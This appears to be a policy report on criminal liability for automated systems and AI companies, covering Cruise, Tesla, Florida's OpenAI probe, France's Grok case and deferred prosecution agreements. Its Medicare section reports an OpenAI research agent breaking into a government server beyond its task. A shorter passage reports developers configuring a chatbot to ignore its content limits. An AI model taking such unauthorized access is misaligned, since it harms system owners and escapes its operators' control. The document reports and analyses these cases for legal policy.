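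The prosecutors in effect treated Autopilot like cruise control, which leaves the driver responsible for the car. They did not charge Tesla, although there was a serious argument that its design encouraged drivers to stop paying attention. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) criticized the system's checks on drivers' attention. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a death in another Autopilot crash and awarded about $243 million against it. Because the case was civil, the jurors could consider the design without deciding whether anyone at Tesla had a guilty mind.

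### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. There was no safety driver to blame. The driver of another car had hit the pedestrian first, throwing her into the taxi's path, and then fled. The taxi braked but struck her. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact and steered the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

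NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Cruise's report described the collision but left out the dragging. An inquiry that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the collision. The inquiry blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but it did not find that staff had intended to mislead them.

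On November 14, 2024, federal prosecutors in San Francisco charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence a federal investigation. The company admitted the facts and signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which required it to pay $500,000, cooperate with the government, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. A court can usually fine a company no more than $500,000 for one federal felony unless the crime produced a measurable gain or loss. NHTSA had already imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million over the same reports.

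A charge over the crash itself would have been much harder to prove. A human driver had caused the first impact, and prosecutors could not charge homicide because the victim survived. Federal law has no general crime of injuring someone through careless engineering. A state prosecutor would have had to show that someone at Cruise knew the car might drive off with a person underneath it and accepted that risk. A charge over the report avoided these problems. People wrote the report, many employees knew about the dragging it left out, and under the federal attribution rule one employee's guilt is enough to convict the company.

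The prosecution probably harmed Cruise less than its regulators had. California had suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Fraud over technology that barely existed

Prosecutors have been much more willing to charge founders with lying about what their software could do. Albert Saniger raised more than $40 million from investors for Nate, a shopping app that promised to use AI to complete a purchase on any website. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. They alleged that the software completed effectively none of the purchases by itself and that workers in a Philippine call centre completed them by hand.

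Eddy Alexandre, the founder of EminiFX, told tens of thousands of investors that a secret automated trading technology would earn them at least 5% a week. He took in about $248 million, left most of it uninvested and lost money on the part he traded. Alexandre pleaded guilty to commodities fraud, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. Vasquez and Aziz Riad, whose cases involved three deaths, received a combined five years of probation.

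Both cases rest on ordinary fraud, which requires no new legal thinking about machines. The same theory could also apply to a frontier developer whose product works. An executive who told investors that a model had passed a safety test it had failed would face much the same charge as Saniger, and prosecutors would not need to prove that the model hurt anyone.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

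On April 21, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting that killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University a year earlier. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner with two counts of first-degree murder and several counts of attempted murder, and intend to seek the death penalty, according to *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026).

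Uthmeier opened the investigation after an initial review of Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), relied on Florida's accomplice rule, under which someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said. The main weakness of the case is that ChatGPT is not a person and an accomplice normally has to intend to help, so prosecutors would need to show that someone at OpenAI had that intention.

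OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and denied responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from many public sources and had not encouraged illegal activity, Schneider reported. She added that the company had volunteered information to the police. The point about public sources would help OpenAI dispute causation, but it would be a much weaker defence if the conversations showed ChatGPT helping to plan the shooting and someone at the company had noticed.

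The subpoenas suggest that prosecutors were looking for such a person. Prosecutors demanded OpenAI's policies and staff training materials on handling users who threaten to harm others or themselves, and on reporting crimes to the police, from a period of more than two years ending on April 17, 2026. They also asked for lists of everyone working on ChatGPT and charts of the company's senior managers on three dates, the last of which was the day of the shooting. The published list of demands doesn't include safety test results or anything about how OpenAI trained the model. If the list is complete, the investigation initially focused on how staff handled dangerous users and did not cover the product's design.

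Uthmeier also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in civil court on June 1. In September he proposed a law that would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The investigation of OpenAI was still under way when he made the proposal (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*), and no charges had followed by the end of that month.

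On September 28 Uthmeier asked the civil court to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had added safety measures, according to Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. Perry (2026) reported in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* that Uthmeier argued the company had admitted it could not regulate its own technology. He filed the request in a state court in Highlands County.

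These choices suggest that Uthmeier doubts a criminal case would succeed under existing law. He would have little need for a new statute if he could already convict a company as its chatbot's accomplice. The civil suit has a lower standard of proof and, unlike a murder charge, lets him ask for an order that governs future models. There are other explanations. Civil and criminal cases can proceed side by side, a murder investigation can easily take more than a year, and Uthmeier, whom the governor had appointed, was running for election that November and had reasons to keep the issue in the news.

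The civil request is also the part that Congress could most easily block. Anthropic's draft bill is meant to keep state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. If a bill like that became law, a judge might have to deny Uthmeier's request for an injunction, depending on which dangers Uthmeier cited, but the criminal investigation could continue.

The same announcement describes a conviction Florida has already won and a pending case, both against users of AI. The convicted man, whose collection of child sexual abuse material was partly AI-generated, was sentenced to 135 years in prison. The second defendant faces 100 charges, 46 of them over AI-generated images.

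### France's investigation of X and Grok

The French case goes furthest in trying to hold a company and its leaders criminally responsible for what a chatbot produced. Paris prosecutors were already investigating the social network X over its algorithms and data when users started making sexual images of real people with its built-in chatbot, Grok. On January 2, 2026, two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Eric Bothorel, complained that Grok had generated thousands of such images without the subjects' consent. The prosecutors added the complaint to their investigation and noted that the offence carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. French law generally lets courts fine a company five times as much as an individual, so the maximum for one offence would be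 €300,000.

On February 3, French police searched X's Paris office with Europol, the EU's police agency. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reports investigators were also looking at the chatbot's posts denying the Holocaust, which is a crime in France. Musk ignored a summons to answer questions on April 20.

The prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges on May 7, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). By then the suspected offences included complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images and the creation of sexual deepfakes. The prosecutors asked the judges to place X Corp, xAI, X.AI Holdings Corp, Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, under formal investigation. This step requires serious or consistent evidence that a suspect took part in an offence,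 but it is neither a conviction nor a decision to hold a trial. The judges can summon suspects to place them under formal investigation, and if a suspect does not appear, a warrant has the same effect. Musk had called the original investigation politically motivated.

The judges did not seem to have taken that step by late August. According to *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026), Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was still calling for it in a book due out on September 2. Her section has used the procedure before. In August 2024, judges placed Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, under formal investigation for complicity in crimes that users committed on the service.

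Complicity is easier to apply to Grok than to Telegram, because X's own chatbot made the images, while Telegram carried what its users sent. Unconfirmed press reports in August said magistrates might go further and treat X as a co-author of its users' offences. In *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X*, Godard (2026) notes that this would break with the long-standing protection for sites that merely host content. Prosecutors would still have to connect the images to people at the company, because under French law a company is criminally liable for offences that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf. The best evidence would be a decision by senior staff to keep the image tool available after they knew how people were using it.

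xAI has tried to place the blame on users. In July 2026 it sued one whom it accused of getting round Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026).

American states have made the argument about design directly, but in lawsuits rather than prosecutions. On November 23, 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X Corp and SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), a summary of reporting by Wired, says the states accuse the companies of deliberately choosing weak safeguards to win users for a product that lagged behind its rivals. The complaints cite internal instructions to presume that users act in good faith and not to assume that "teenage" or "girl" refers to a minor. They also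 allege that xAI sent the national centre for missing and exploited children tens of thousands of reports so incomplete that the centre could not act on 90% of them. If the states can prove those allegations, a prosecutor would have better evidence of conscious risk-taking than anyone had against Uber.

### The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that it was an internal agent without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent got the server to carry out instructions without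 a password, read internal files and created a small test file.

OpenAI's security staff had documented the break-in by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On September 10, 83 days after the break-in, the company emailed a public address for security tips, and nobody noticed the message until the next day. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public that month and said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI apologized and set up an Australian task force, The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported.

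Nothing published by early December 2026 points to a criminal investigation. The government ordered a rapid review, and Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists policy, security and AI agencies as running it, but no police force.

If a person had done the same thing on purpose, it would very probably have been a crime. Australia's federal Criminal Code punishes unauthorized access to, or modification of, restricted data with up to two years in prison. Someone "causes" the access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and OpenAI's decision to run the agent with internet access probably meets that test. But the defendant must also intend the access and know that it is unauthorized, and no one has shown that the employees who launched the research task did either. A prosecutor could use the Code's corporate culture provisions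 to argue that OpenAI tolerated agents that break rules. That would require evidence about the company's practices, and one incident that its own review uncovered two months later is weak evidence.

Prosecutors also could not easily have copied the Cruise case, in which the company made a false report to an agency that was entitled to a true one. OpenAI's report was late, but nothing suggests it was false, and Australia had no rule requiring AI developers to report such incidents.

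The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), concentrates on that gap. It calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting within fixed deadlines. Bot Mutiny reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, including options for a "failure to prevent" offence. If Australia followed the British model for bribery, a company could be guilty when its agent broke into a computer, even if no employee had known, unless the company had taken proper precautions. Such an offence would fit the Medicare breach far better than the existing one.

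### Where the charges have fallen

| Event | Who faced charges, and for what | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uber crash, Tempe, 2018 | The safety driver, for negligent homicide | Guilty plea to endangerment; three years' probation |
| Tesla crash, Gardena, 2019 | The driver, for vehicular manslaughter | No-contest plea; two years' probation |
| Cruise crash, San Francisco, 2023 | The company, for a false record | Deferred prosecution; $500,000 |
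| EminiFX | The founder, for commodities fraud | Nine years in prison |
| Nate | The founder, for securities and wire fraud | Charged in 2025 |
| Florida State University shooting, 2025 | The gunman, for murder; nobody at OpenAI | Investigation of OpenAI open in September 2026 |
| Grok's sexual images, France | Nobody at X or xAI by late August 2026 | Before investigating judges |
| Medicare portal breach, 2026 | Nobody | Policy review |

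In these cases, prosecutors have charged the people closest to the harm and people or companies that made false statements. Nobody has been charged for deciding how an automated system should behave. But eight events are too few to establish a rule, and cases from related fields show that prosecutors do sometimes bring charges over design decisions.

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. The company pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017 and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, and American courts sent two of its employees to prison. Practice Fusion, which sold software that doctors use for patient records, took about $1 million from an opioid maker to design an alert that steered doctors towards the opioid maker's type of painkiller. The alert appeared more than 230 million times. In 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million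 to settle criminal and civil cases over this and other conduct.

Software developers have also been convicted over what users did with their products. In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted Roman Storm, a developer of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. Tornado Cash automatically pools and redistributes cryptocurrency, which makes the funds hard to trace, and criminals had used the service to move stolen money. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions.

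The clearest counterexample comes from China, where a Shanghai court in September 2025 sentenced two developers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, to four years and 18 months in prison for producing obscene material for profit. They had written instructions that made the underlying model ignore its limits on sexual content. The court treated the way they configured the chatbot as the crime, and they appealed.

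In the Volkswagen, Practice Fusion and Alien Chat cases, the designers wanted the result that the law forbids. Volkswagen meant to cheat the test, Practice Fusion meant to earn its kickback, and the men behind Alien Chat meant their chatbot to write sexual material. Uber's engineers, by contrast, did not want their car to hit anyone. So prosecutors are reluctant to judge only some design decisions. They will charge one that serves a forbidden purpose, but they have yet to charge one that merely accepted too much risk, which is the kind of fault that matters most for a frontier developer.

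The Cruise case also depended on a civil rule, NHTSA's order to report crashes. Without that order, Cruise would not have filed the false report that led to the charge. If Congress overrode state AI reporting rules without replacing them, as the House ban would have done, prosecutors would lose the reporting duty that makes this kind of charge possible. They could still charge developers with defrauding investors or customers. The FRONTIER Act would create federal reporting duties, so a developer that lied in a report could face the same charge as Cruise.

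The practice of charging human operators may not last, because some automated vehicles have none. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn and had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026 California has let officers send the company a notice instead. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, goes further by protecting the person in the car from prosecution for how the car drove itself. It also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information from the regulator or provide false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured.

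## Have deferred prosecutions deterred companies from offending again?

Large companies that face federal charges rarely go to trial. Prosecutors settled with Cruise through a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), and a frontier developer in similar trouble would probably ask for one too. If criminal law became the main check on AI companies, much of the enforcement would take the form of DPAs, so it matters whether companies that sign them stop breaking the law.

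### How the agreements work

A case typically begins with a tip, a regulator's referral or the company's own report. The company hires a law firm to investigate and passes the findings to prosecutors, who give it credit for cooperating. Prosecutors also weigh how serious the crime was, how many managers took part, whether the company has offended before, and how badly a conviction would hurt innocent people such as employees and pensioners.

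If prosecutors decide to defer, they negotiate an agreement with the company. The company admits a written statement of facts, pays a penalty, often compensates victims and promises to improve its compliance programme, the internal system meant to prevent and detect crime. Sometimes it must also pay for an independent monitor who checks on the company and reports to the government.

Prosecutors then file the charge in court together with the agreement, and the case stops for two or three years. If the company keeps its promises, prosecutors ask the judge to dismiss the charge. If it does not, they can go ahead with the prosecution and use the admitted facts as evidence. Under a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), the company makes similar promises but prosecutors normally file no charge, so no judge is involved.

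Judges have little say over deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs). The law professor Kaleb Byars explained on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) that a federal judge can reject a guilty plea if its terms seem wrong, but almost certainly cannot reject a DPA with the same terms. The Justice Department also usually reserves the right to decide alone whether a company has broken its agreement.

Prosecutors first used deferral for individuals, mostly minor offenders. *DPA DOA* (2015), a law journal article that argues for barring companies from deferred prosecution agreements, traces the corporate version to 1992. It remained rare until a Justice Department memo encouraged it in 2003. The department signed fewer than five agreements a year before then and more than 40 in 2007, according to *Soft on Corporate Crime* (Claypool, 2019), a report for the campaign group Public Citizen.

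Deferred prosecutions spare prosecutors the cost and uncertainty of a trial. The company helps them investigate its own employees, and they can require changes to how it is run. Prosecutors most often justify these agreements by citing the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after its indictment in 2002.

### Was Arthur Andersen typical?

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its staff shredded documents about Enron, an energy company it audited that collapsed in 2001. After talks about a deferred prosecution failed, prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it that June. Federal regulators do not let convicted felons audit public companies, so the firm gave up that business, and most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other jobs. In 2005, when almost nothing was left of the firm,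 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had not told jurors that they could convict only if they found that the firm knew it was doing wrong.

Prosecutors became wary of convicting large companies after the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen, a reluctance sometimes called the "Andersen effect". But Andersen may have been a special case. Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, cites research by Gabriel Markoff, who followed companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that went out of business because of the conviction. Auditors depend heavily on their reputation for honesty, and many of Andersen's clients had left before the verdict.

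Markoff's finding doesn't fully resolve the worry, because prosecutors may have offered deferrals to the companies that a conviction would have destroyed. Banks, drug companies and defence contractors can lose licences or government business if convicted.

A conviction would threaten an AI developer less than an auditor. The developer needs no licence to release a model, and no rule forbids its customers from buying from a convicted company. Federal agencies could withhold contracts, and some investors might leave. This would hurt a laboratory with large government contracts, but it would not immediately put it out of business.

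### How large a penalty has to be

In the standard economic account of deterrence, which goes back to Gary Becker's work in 1968, breaking the law is worthwhile unless the chance of punishment multiplied by the size of the punishment exceeds the gain. Suppose an AI developer earns an extra $500 million by skipping its final safety tests and releasing a model three months early. If the chance of punishment is 10%, the penalty must be more than $5 billion to deter it, because 10% of $5 billion is $500 million.

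Federal law would usually not allow a fine that large. For most felonies, a court can fine a company up to $500,000, twice what it gained from the crime, or twice what its victims lost, whichever is greatest. If the victims' losses were small or hard to prove, the maximum in this example would be $1 billion.

| Chance of punishment | Penalty that cancels a $500 million gain | Maximum fine at twice the gain |
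|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| 25% | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 75% | $667 million | $1 billion |

The largest possible fine, twice the gain, is enough to cancel the gain only if the company has at least a 50% chance of being punished. Delay raises the penalty needed. If the company can earn 10% a year on the money and the case takes five years, the penalty that cancels the gain at a 10% chance of punishment rises from $5 billion to about $8 billion.

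The other half of the rule, which allows a fine of up to twice the victims' loss, is more useful when the harm is large. If the skipped tests led to a cyberattack that cost its victims $3 billion, the court could fine the company up to $6 billion, which would deter it even if the chance of being fined were only 10%. But since the Supreme Court's decision in *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), a jury has to find the amount of the gain or loss beyond reasonable doubt if the fine depends on it. A judge can also decline to apply the rule if the calculation would make sentencing too long or complicated.

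Prosecutors rarely ask for the maximum penalty in deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs). Haugh and McCartney (2024), in *DPA Discounts*, studied more than ten years of agreements in foreign bribery cases and found that the penalties were consistently discounted. Kaleb Byars examined the 39 DPAs he found from 2021 to 2024 and told Corporate Crime Reporter that about two thirds set a penalty below the federal sentencing guidelines range (*Kaleb Byars on the Case for Judicial Review of Deferred Prosecution Agreements*).

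The calculation leaves out costs other than the fine. Walmart agreed to pay $137 million in 2019 to settle a foreign bribery case, but Shirley notes that the company estimated the cost of its internal investigations and compliance improvements at more than $900 million. The calculation also treats the company as one person. An executive whose bonus depends on an early release may care little about a fine that shareholders will pay years later, and would care much more about prison. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, found that prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of the 306 corporate agreements they signed between 2001 and 2014.

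### What the studies found

Most research relies on the Corporate Prosecution Registry, a database that Garrett built with the librarian Jon Ashley. The field is young, and De Franco, Small and Wahid (2019) believed theirs was the first empirical study of how DPAs affect a company's longer-term performance.

Claypool used the registry to argue that the agreements "do not work". He counted 535 of them since 1992 and found 38 companies that the Justice Department took further criminal action against after a first agreement. Twenty-four of the 38 received another DPA or NPA. Thirty-six had appeared on a list of the world's 2,000 biggest public companies.

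His own figures imply that only about one company in 13 reoffended. The 38 companies account for 78 of the agreements, and the other 457 belong to companies with no known repeat. The true rate must be higher, since some companies had signed only recently and some crimes never come to light. In 2021 the Justice Department said that 10% to 20% of its significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with it before. The department was counting cases rather than companies, so a persistent offender appears several times. JPMorgan, for example, signed four agreements between 2001 and 2018.

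Claypool's evidence on enforcement is stronger. The threat to revive the charge is meant to make companies comply, but he found only seven cases in which the department had punished a breach, and in four of those it merely extended the agreement. Of the 38 repeat offenders, 12 had faced new criminal enforcement before an earlier agreement had expired. A threat that prosecutors carry out about 1% of the time adds very little deterrence.

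Counting repeat offenders can't show whether a conviction would have worked better. Shirley tried to find out using 212 settlements between federal prosecutors and American public companies. Some were guilty pleas, and the rest were deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreements, which she treated as one group. She compared the two groups by how each company's record changed after its first settlement, controlling for stable differences between companies and for trends that affected all of them.

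Shirley found that companies with a deferral were less likely than before to face another federal prosecution, but she found no such drop after guilty pleas. Companies with a deferral were also less likely to face enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over their accounts. She suggests that the reforms required by the agreements may explain these improvements, but the companies were more likely than before to violate other federal, state and local regulations.

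Another possible explanation is that prosecutors choose which companies get a deferral, and they do not publish their reasons. Suppose they offer one to every company that has already fired the guilty managers and insist on a guilty plea from the rest. If 10% of the first group and 20% of the second reoffend, deferrals will appear to halve reoffending even if they have no effect. Shirley's method removes differences between companies that stay constant over time, but it cannot adjust for whether a company was already reforming when it signed. She says her results show associations, not effects.

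Prosecutors also control the measure of reoffending, because they decide whether to bring a second case. If they are reluctant to admit that an agreement failed, they will bring fewer second cases against companies that signed one, and those companies will appear to reoffend less than they do. Regulators have no such stake, which may be why the two measures disagree. Another possible reason is that companies with new compliance programmes find and report more of their own violations.

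Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023), in *Out of Site, Out of Mind*, studied whether monitors made a difference among companies with agreements. Companies with monitors committed fewer violations while the monitor was there and more after the monitor left, which suggests that supervision helps for as long as it lasts. This pattern is harder to explain by selection because the study follows the same companies over time, although companies may also behave well for a while simply because they know that prosecutors are watching.

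In 2016, Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues published a systematic review of 58 studies of corporate crime. They found that legal punishment alone had mixed effects, and that combining several measures, such as regular inspections and penalties, worked best.

None of these studies measures general deterrence, the effect on companies that have never faced a charge. That effect may matter more for AI, because there are only a few developers and all of them would watch a prosecution of one. To measure it, researchers would need to know how companies would have behaved without the threat of prosecution, but every company faces that threat, so they have no comparison group.

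### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system that the pilots barely knew about had pushed the nose down. Prosecutors concluded that two Boeing employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about changes to the system. On January 7, 2021, they charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (DPA).

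Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a fraud charge over the 737 Max (Levin, *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle 737 Max fraud charge*, 2021). The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, slightly less than a tenth of the total. Another $1.77 billion was for the airlines that had bought the aircraft, and $500 million was for the families of the dead (AIN, *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds*, 2021). Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor because they blamed specific individuals and did not think the misconduct was pervasive, according to PubK, a news service on government contracts.

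A jury acquitted the only person they charged, a former technical pilot, in March 2022. His lawyers had called him a scapegoat.

The victims' families learned of Boeing's deal with the Justice Department only after it was done. A representative had asked about the case in February 2020, and the department had wrongly told her that there was no criminal investigation. Judge Reed O'Connor, in Texas, later ruled that the department had violated the families' right to be consulted, but that he could not change the agreement.

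On January 5, 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year deferred prosecution agreement was due to end, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 Max in flight. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the department told the court in May that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an effective programme to prevent and detect fraud across its operations. In 2021, prosecutors had decided that Boeing could run the programme without a monitor.

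The threat worked at first, and Boeing agreed that July to plead guilty and accept a monitor. O'Connor rejected the plea in December, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor. He scheduled the trial for June 2025.

The trial never took place. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department signed an NPA and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families and internal improvements, according to McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026). It would have no independent monitor and would choose its own compliance consultant.

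In *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2025), Judge O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas granted the request to dismiss the case, but he plainly thought the dismissal was a mistake. Prosecutors had told him that a trial was risky. He called this "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime. The deal, he wrote, "fails to secure the necessary accountability". But under his circuit's precedents, a judge can refuse a dismissal only if prosecutors acted in bad faith, for example by taking a bribe.

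Some families asked the Fifth Circuit to intervene, and it refused in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The judges reasoned that the families' objections to the 2021 agreement came too late because Boeing's breach had released the government from it. In 2023 the same court had turned the families away for coming too early. Their lawyer complained about this in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). The court also held that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal, and in May it declined to rehear the case, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

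The families were divided over the deal. Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 of them supported it, McGraw Hill reports, and many did not want to relive the crashes at a trial that could end in no more than a fine and probation.

Boeing's case also shows how much a fine can depend on the way harm is measured. Prosecutors put Boeing's gain at $243.6 million, the money saved by sparing pilots extra simulator training, and twice that is $487.2 million. Lawyers for some of the families counted the losses from the crashes instead and asked for $24.78 billion. The department used the smaller figure and credited Boeing for what it had paid in 2021.

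A company that breached its agreement therefore received another one, on easier terms than the plea it had accepted, and companies that sign such agreements in future will know this.

### General Motors

General Motors (GM) kept its deferred prosecution agreement. For years it had sold small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. Staff knew of the danger by 2012, but the company did not tell NHTSA, the car safety regulator, until February 2014, although the rules required it to report the defect within five working days. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

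In September 2015 GM signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, paid $900 million and accepted a monitor. Prosecutors charged it with hiding the defect from NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, and with wire fraud, since it had advertised the cars as safe, but they charged no employees. Preet Bharara, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, pointed out that federal law had no crime of selling a car with a deadly defect. Federal law also has no crime of selling an AI model with a deadly defect.

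GM completed its deferred prosecution agreement, and a judge dismissed the charge in 2018. Six years later its subsidiary Cruise signed one over a misleading report to the same regulator. Different people ran Cruise, and its offence was much less serious, so this is weak evidence that the first agreement failed. Whether it counts as reoffending also depends on the method, since a researcher who tracks corporate groups would count GM as a repeat offender, while one who tracks legal entities would count two first offences.

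### What a conviction did for PG&E

Critics of DPAs want more convictions, and the case of PG&E, the utility convicted in 2016 over the San Bruno explosion, shows what a conviction can and can't do. Prosecutors sought a fine of up to $562 million under a rule that allows fines of twice the offender's gain, but they dropped the claim while the jury was deliberating, which cut the maximum to $6 million. In January 2017 the judge fined PG&E $3 million, put it on probation for five years and ordered it to accept a monitor.

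In November 2018, less than two years into PG&E's probation, a worn hook on one of the company's power lines broke and started the Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. PG&E pleaded guilty in June 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one count of unlawfully starting a fire. The state court fined it about $3.5 million, the most the law allowed. By then the company had filed for bankruptcy, mainly because of civil claims over wildfires, and it agreed to a $13.5 billion settlement with victims.

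William Alsup, the federal judge who took over PG&E's probation, ordered the company to trim more trees, questioned it about individual fires and made its directors visit Paradise. When probation ended in January 2022, he wrote that PG&E had been on a "crime spree" and remained a danger to California. By his count, it had started at least 31 wildfires during the five years of probation, killing 113 people.

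PG&E offended again despite a conviction, a monitor and a determined judge. This was partly because the company had neglected thousands of miles of old lines in a drying landscape, and no court order could get them repaired quickly. The judge, William Alsup, also had to leave most decisions to the state's utility regulator. An AI developer could withdraw a dangerous model in an afternoon, so a court order might be more effective there.

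### Britain's agreements and the trials that followed

Britain introduced DPAs in 2014, for companies only. An agreement takes effect only if a judge finds that it is in the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate, a power American judges lack. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes complex fraud and bribery, concluded 12 DPAs between 2015 and 2021. The largest was with the aircraft maker Airbus, which agreed in 2020 to pay about €991 million in Britain as part of a settlement with three countries.

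The agreements described wrongdoing in detail, but the SFO struggled to prove it against individuals. After Tesco's supermarket business agreed to pay a £129 million penalty over false accounting, the SFO prosecuted three former executives. The judge ruled in 2018 that the evidence against two of them was too weak to put to the jury, and the third went free soon afterwards. Trials linked to the DPAs of Sarclad, a steel technology firm, and Güralp, which makes seismic instruments, ended in acquittals in 2019. The cases against former managers at the outsourcing companies Serco and G4S collapsed in 2021 and 2023, the Serco case because the SFO had failed to disclose documents to the defence.

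In all five cases, a company paid a penalty for a crime, but no court convicted anyone of it. Perhaps the individuals were guilty and the SFO ran poor trials. Or the companies may have admitted too much, since directors who want to end an investigation have little reason to defend former colleagues. Even a careful judge could not tell which, because the prosecutor and the company had agreed on the facts they presented. An AI developer would be tempted to blame an engineer who had already left.

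Most of the British cases arose under the old rule that a company is guilty only through its directing mind. Without DPAs, if the SFO could not convict the executives, it would probably have got nothing from the company either.

### The case for deferral

The best argument for deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) is that without one, prosecutors might have lost to a well-funded company with a novel defence, or never brought the case. Critics who compare a DPA with a conviction assume that prosecutors could have won one. No court has yet ruled on when an AI developer is criminally reckless about a model. A prosecutor may reasonably prefer an agreement that provides money for victims, an honest account of what happened and three years of supervision to the risk of an acquittal that discourages the next case.

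Shirley points out that guilty pleas are less likely to come with a monitor or a probation period, so a company can plead guilty, pay a penalty and have nothing more to do with prosecutors. If supervision is what deters reoffending, a plea without it may be the more lenient outcome.

Jennifer Arlen and Cindy Alexander, who study corporate crime, argue that investors and customers react to what a settlement reveals about a company, regardless of the settlement's legal form. David Uhlmann, a former head of the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, accepted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Debate Heats Up Over Use of Deferred Prosecution Agreements* that a settlement's form may not predict future harm, but objected that prosecutors had no policy on when to insist on a plea. He has also long argued that a conviction expresses a moral judgment that a contract cannot, an argument that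 does not depend on reoffending rates.

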